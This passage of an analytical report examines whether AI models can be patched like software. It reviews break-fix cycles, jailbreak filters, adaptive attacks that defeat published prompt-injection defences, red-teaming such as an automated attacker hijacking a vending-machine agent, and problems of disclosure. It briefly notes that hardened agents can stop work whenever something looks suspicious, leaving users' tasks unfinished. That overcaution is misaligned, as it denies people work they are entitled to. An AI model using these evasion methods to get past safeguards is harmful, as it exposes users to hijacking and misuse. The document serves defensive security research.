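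Bullwinkel and colleagues rightly credit both security-first design and layered defences for progress against memory-safety flaws, but that progress was slow. In 2019, Microsoft reported that these flaws still made up about 70% of those it patched each year. Simple overflows had become much harder to exploit by then, but the large fall in Android's memory-safety flaws came after 2019, decades after programmers first understood the problem.

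Defenders of AI systems can already adopt patching and layered protection from software security. But they have no equivalent of Rust for the model itself, because nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model treat a stranger's text purely as data. Until someone does, new models may introduce weaknesses as fast as developers can patch the old ones.

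## Whether AI systems can be patched as software is

Programmers can usually correct a mistake in ordinary code for good, but developers have less control over the result when they try to fix a language model. The monitor-and-update approach depends on how well such fixes work against people trying to get around them.

### How a patch to a model differs from a patch to software

An engineer who finds a buffer overflow can add the missing check on the input's length. The check covers every input that is too long, including ones nobody has tried, because it tests the property that causes the overflow. The engineer can also resend the input that triggered the overflow and see the same result every time. Software patches sometimes fail, but an engineer can usually find out why by reading the code.

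When a model answers a disguised harmful request, the developer can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code, because the answer comes from billions of learned numbers and nobody can reliably identify the ones responsible. Instead, the developer trains the model on examples of the disguise, paired with refusals, until it is likely to refuse. The model may learn to recognise the disguise in general, or only the wording of the examples. The training can also change its answers to unrelated questions. Because a model's output varies from run to run, one refusal after the patch is weak evidence that the patch worked.

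AI developers have borrowed regression testing from software engineers, rerunning the inputs that caused past failures on each new version. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and also ran new automated attacks. A regression test can show that an old jailbreak has started working again, but a reworded version may work even when the original fails.

Other kinds of patch don't change the model, but each has drawbacks. Rewording the system prompt takes minutes, but the model may not follow the new wording. A filter uses computing power on every request and blocks some harmless ones. Removing a tool works immediately, but users lose whatever the tool did for them. An operator can also be stricter with particular accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This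 avoids extra refusals for everyone else, but a biologist whose account was wrongly flagged would find the model much less useful.

AI developers can patch some flaws in their products as any other software company would, because those flaws do not come from the model's training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite one that let an eavesdropper reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by measuring the length of each piece of text. The fix was to transmit the data more securely, and retraining the model would not have helped.

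### Patches tested on known attacks

Microsoft used break-fix cycles on Phi-3, a family of small language models. In each cycle, staff collected examples of harmful requests with good answers, trained the models on them and ran standard safety tests. They then gave the best versions to a red team and used its findings to choose the next examples. Microsoft reported in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) that several cycles reduced harmful answers by an average of 75%. It measured this on prompts from the same red team whose findings had guided the training, so the figure may overstate the protection against new attacks.

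The patched models also refused many requests that they should have answered. The three Phi-3 models refused between 12% and 26% of a public set of 250 harmless prompts. Their predecessor, Phi-2, had refused only 0.4%, but it had also refused hardly any harmful prompts. A model can refuse harmful prompts as often as Phi-3 did without refusing so many harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones, compared with 79% and 12.4% for Phi-3-medium.

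Some weaknesses remained after the cycles. The red team could still lead Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the family, into producing harmful content through role-play over several turns, in all four languages that the team tried. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), strings of characters that the red team had computed to attack Phi-3-medium did not work on Phi-4, the next generation. But Phi-4 was a different model, so this may be only weak evidence about the patches.

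In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a faster kind of patch. They assumed a developer would miss some jailbreaks at first, discover them later and then try to block all similar ones. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they took one successful example and had a language model write 1,000 variations on it. They then retrained an input filter on these variations, along with harmless requests.

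The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6% for variants the filter had not seen, such as the same trick with a different code. An attack that had worked half the time before the patch would now work about once in 500 tries, or once in 31 for an unseen variant. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Most of the improvement came from the variations. Without them, attacks of both sorts still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000.

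This is good evidence that a developer can block a family of prompts after seeing one member of it. But Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants beforehand, so nobody in the experiment studied the new filter to find a way past it. They acknowledge that attackers who learn how the patch works may be able to design attacks against it.

### Attacks designed around the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. Researchers had often tested such defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that took no account of the defence. The team's software proposed a prompt, observed how the defence responded, kept the most promising attempts and changed them, then repeated the process. The team also held a competition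 in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How it is meant to work | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Marks or repeats the text the model should trust, or adds a protective instruction | Over 95% success against all three |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Teaches the model from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% success |
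| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | 71% success against PIGuard, over 90% against the others |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a hidden check that attackers aren't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel failed every time; 95% success against MELON once the attacker knew its design |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks in a standard test succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96% on the same tasks. A company that had relied on the first figure would have greatly underestimated its risk from a skilled attacker.

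These results are a strong reason to distrust any patch tested only on the attack that prompted it, but they don't show that the defences are worthless. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, so some of the 12 may still make attacks considerably harder. The researchers accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. Most of the filters they tested were also small models, much weaker than the ones leading developers now use.

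On a subset of the tests, the automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human attacker succeeded on each test. A developer who tests a patch only with automated attacks could therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

Nobody seems to have published a retest of all 12 defences. The best evidence about what has held up since then comes from newer defences whose developers expected adaptive attackers.

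### Rebuilding a filter

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model writes to fit a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one filter to read the user's prompts and another to read the model's answers. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computation.

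Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that exploited this division. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to put back together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and the answer together. This fix is closer to the engineer's length check than to retraining on more examples, because the new filter has information the old filters lacked.

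The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old filters. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost by checking most traffic with a cheaper filter. In the final version, this is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity, which passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Red-teamers attacked each version:

| Version | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost relative to old filters | Real requests refused |
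|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters (old design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if the attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found too few serious weaknesses to rank the three new versions. If the final version were no better than the two-stage one, they would still have found one serious weakness or none about 48% of the time. Together, the new versions had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. The questions and rewards changed between rounds, so this comparison is also imperfect.

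Red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. But experts working outside the reward programme had used automated tools and a lot of effort to find some for the two-stage version. A month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that later got past Anthropic's filters in a test on biology. The filters had become cheaper to run and harder for people to break, but a new method of attack could still defeat them.

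The fall in wrong refusals matters because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that refuses 0.38% of requests blocks 38,000 a day, and one that refuses 0.05% blocks 5,000. Even if the second filter catches every attack, 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. An operator that adds a new filter for each reported jailbreak could soon block far more customers than attackers.

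### Training against an automated attacker

Retraining a model to resist prompt injection can look much more successful than it is. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attackers to write injections, then trained Gemini 2.5 on the successful ones paired with safe responses. In a set of 1,799 prompts, injections written for Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

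Shi and colleagues then let three automated attackers adapt to the new model and try to steal a user's passport number through an email tool or a calendar tool. Success rates were on average 47 percentage points lower than against Gemini 2.0. One attacker, which mostly produced random-looking text, saw its success rate on the calendar task fall from 98.6% to zero. But the rate for another, which rewrote its attacks in ordinary language, fell only from 100% to 94.6%. That attacker also found its best attack on the new model in 2,160 queries, half the 4,320 it had needed for Gemini 2.0.

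The patch therefore made the calendar task almost no harder to break. Shi and colleagues think the new model's greater ability partly offset its training, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Adding a written warning to the prompt helped much more, cutting the 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would hinder a user who wanted to send her passport number to a travel agent.

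The best published evidence that retraining can work comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while training those models to resist it. GPT-Red earned rewards for hijacking a defender, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find different attacks. In a set of new scenarios, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, so the human advantage that Nasr and colleagues observed may be disappearing.

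OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI also checked whether the attacks were failing just because the model had become less capable or started refusing legitimate requests, and reported that its normal abilities were unaffected.

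This is a large improvement, but OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before it used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. The defender therefore moved second, whereas a real attacker can study the finished model. A low failure rate can also leave many victims when attacks are cheap to send. If one malicious email in 2,000 works, someone who sends a million will hijack about 500 agents. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days. A month earlier, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

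Retraining a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden used two automated tools to attack the same small model. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other failed 11.

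A gap of that size on 40 tasks could be due to chance, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks, so thousands of examples covered only a few weaknesses. A company that advertises how many attacks it has trained against may therefore be counting many versions of the same attack.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz notes that agents hardened in the usual ways can learn to stop work whenever something looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. The agent trained with PIPETTE completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original agent. Standard attacks almost never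 worked on it, but attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

Patches to AI systems can work, and some now hold up fairly well against attackers who adapt. The most successful patches changed the information available to the defence or covered many attack techniques. Patches that add more examples of a known attack have been much less effective.

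### Reporting a weakness to everyone who has it

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells its maker privately and waits for a patch before publishing the details. The public notice lists the affected versions, so users can check whether they need the patch.

Disclosure of AI weaknesses starts much as it does for software. Davies says his team at the UK's AI Security Institute has found and reported attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to OpenAI, and on constitutional classifiers to Anthropic, and has worked with both companies on fixes. After two years of this work, his team had still jailbroken every model it had tested.

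Later steps are harder to copy from software. Someone who finds a jailbreak can rarely list the affected versions, because the same prompt may work on models from several companies, and on some of them only occasionally. A public notice can also do more harm than it would for software, where it can often name a faulty component without explaining how to attack it. An accurate description of a jailbreak may be all an attacker needs. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far software disclosure practices could help with AI safeguards.

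One jailbreak may need a separate fix at every company it affects. When many software products share a faulty piece of code, its maintainer can write one patch for everybody to install. But when the same jailbreak works on three developers' models, there is no shared faulty code to patch, so each developer has to retrain its own model or filter and check for side effects.

Sometimes the company that finds a weakness doesn't control the system that has it. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, but the new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

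Such problems can spread widely, as they have with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI assistants to other software. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and gave it to an independent foundation a year later. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. By 25 November 2026, developers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had no patch.

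Most of the flaws came from mistakes in how developers implemented MCP, so changing the protocol would not fix them. Each developer has to repair its own program. One flaw, in a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the researchers bypass some checks on who was making a request and carry out unauthorised operations in a test account. AWS confirmed the flaw in October and advised users to upgrade. As with any other software, users who didn't upgrade remained vulnerable.

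Alt Security has a commercial reason to draw attention to such flaws, and the report doesn't say how serious the private ones are. But the flaws are ordinary programming mistakes with known kinds of remedy, and many had not yet been fixed. Weaknesses in the models themselves will probably take at least as long to fix across the industry.

### What a patch can't reach

A developer has no control over copies of a model that people have downloaded. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's learned numbers, or weights, so anyone can run a copy. Microsoft did this with Phi-3. If Microsoft later trained a safer version, people who already had the old one could keep using it.

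Whether this matters depends on who owns the copy of the model. In a prompt injection, the owner is usually the victim and has good reason to install a better version. In a jailbreak, the owner is the attacker, who will keep whichever version is easiest to misuse. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models against attackers who have the weights.

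Only the break-fix cycles that a developer completes before releasing an open-weight model are sure to reach every copy. This is a strong argument for demanding more evidence before someone publishes a dangerous model's weights, even from people who would otherwise rely on monitoring and patching.

Copies of a model built into phones, cars or machines can miss updates because the device is offline, its maker has stopped supporting it, or its owner ignores the update. If 10 million phones contain a model and 90% of them receive a patch, a million remain vulnerable. An attacker who can send messages to all 10 million can reach the vulnerable phones without knowing which they are.

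Companies also keep old models running on their own servers because customers have built products around them. A service still using GPT-5.1 would be exposed to the attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time, however well GPT-5.6 Sol resisted it. The developer could force customers to move to the new model, but they would then have to repeat their tests. A newer version isn't always safer either, as FAR.AI found when it compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3.

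A patch also cannot undo harm that has already happened. Peng and colleagues distinguish misuse that requires a long series of exchanges with a jailbroken model from misuse that requires only a few. If a criminal needs a model's help every day for three months, a patch in the first week may still ruin the project.

### Limiting what the system may do

Designers can prepare for the failures that patches miss by limiting what the system can do. An email assistant that can write only to people in the user's address book can't send her files to a stranger, even if attackers hijack it, but it could still embarrass her by sending them to a colleague.

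Users can set some limits themselves. OpenAI recommends using its Atlas browser agent while logged out of websites unless a task requires an account. A malicious page can't make the agent send money from a bank account it can't access. OpenAI also advises people to give the agent specific tasks instead of telling it to read their email and do whatever is needed. A specific request makes an attack harder but doesn't restrict the agent as firmly as logging out does.

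Designers can go further by locking the agent's plan before it reads anything a stranger might have written. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the program can allow the agent only to read the messages and show her the summary. A message that tells the agent to forward her files then has no effect, because forwarding isn't in the plan. An attacker could still put false information in the summary. The design is also less suited to tasks where the agent has to read an email to find out what to do next, because it can't settle its whole plan beforehand.

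The software that enforces these limits can have flaws too. The researchers got around the AWS tool's check on who was making a request. But AWS could release a corrected version and tell its users to install it, and engineers could test the repair by sending the same request again. Flaws in security decisions are therefore easier to patch when designers move those decisions out of the model and into ordinary code.

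Restricting a model's permissions offers little protection when the answer itself is harmful. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only text, so removing the model's tools doesn't stop them. The developer has to rely on training, filters and checks on who is asking, or decide not to release a model that can give those instructions.
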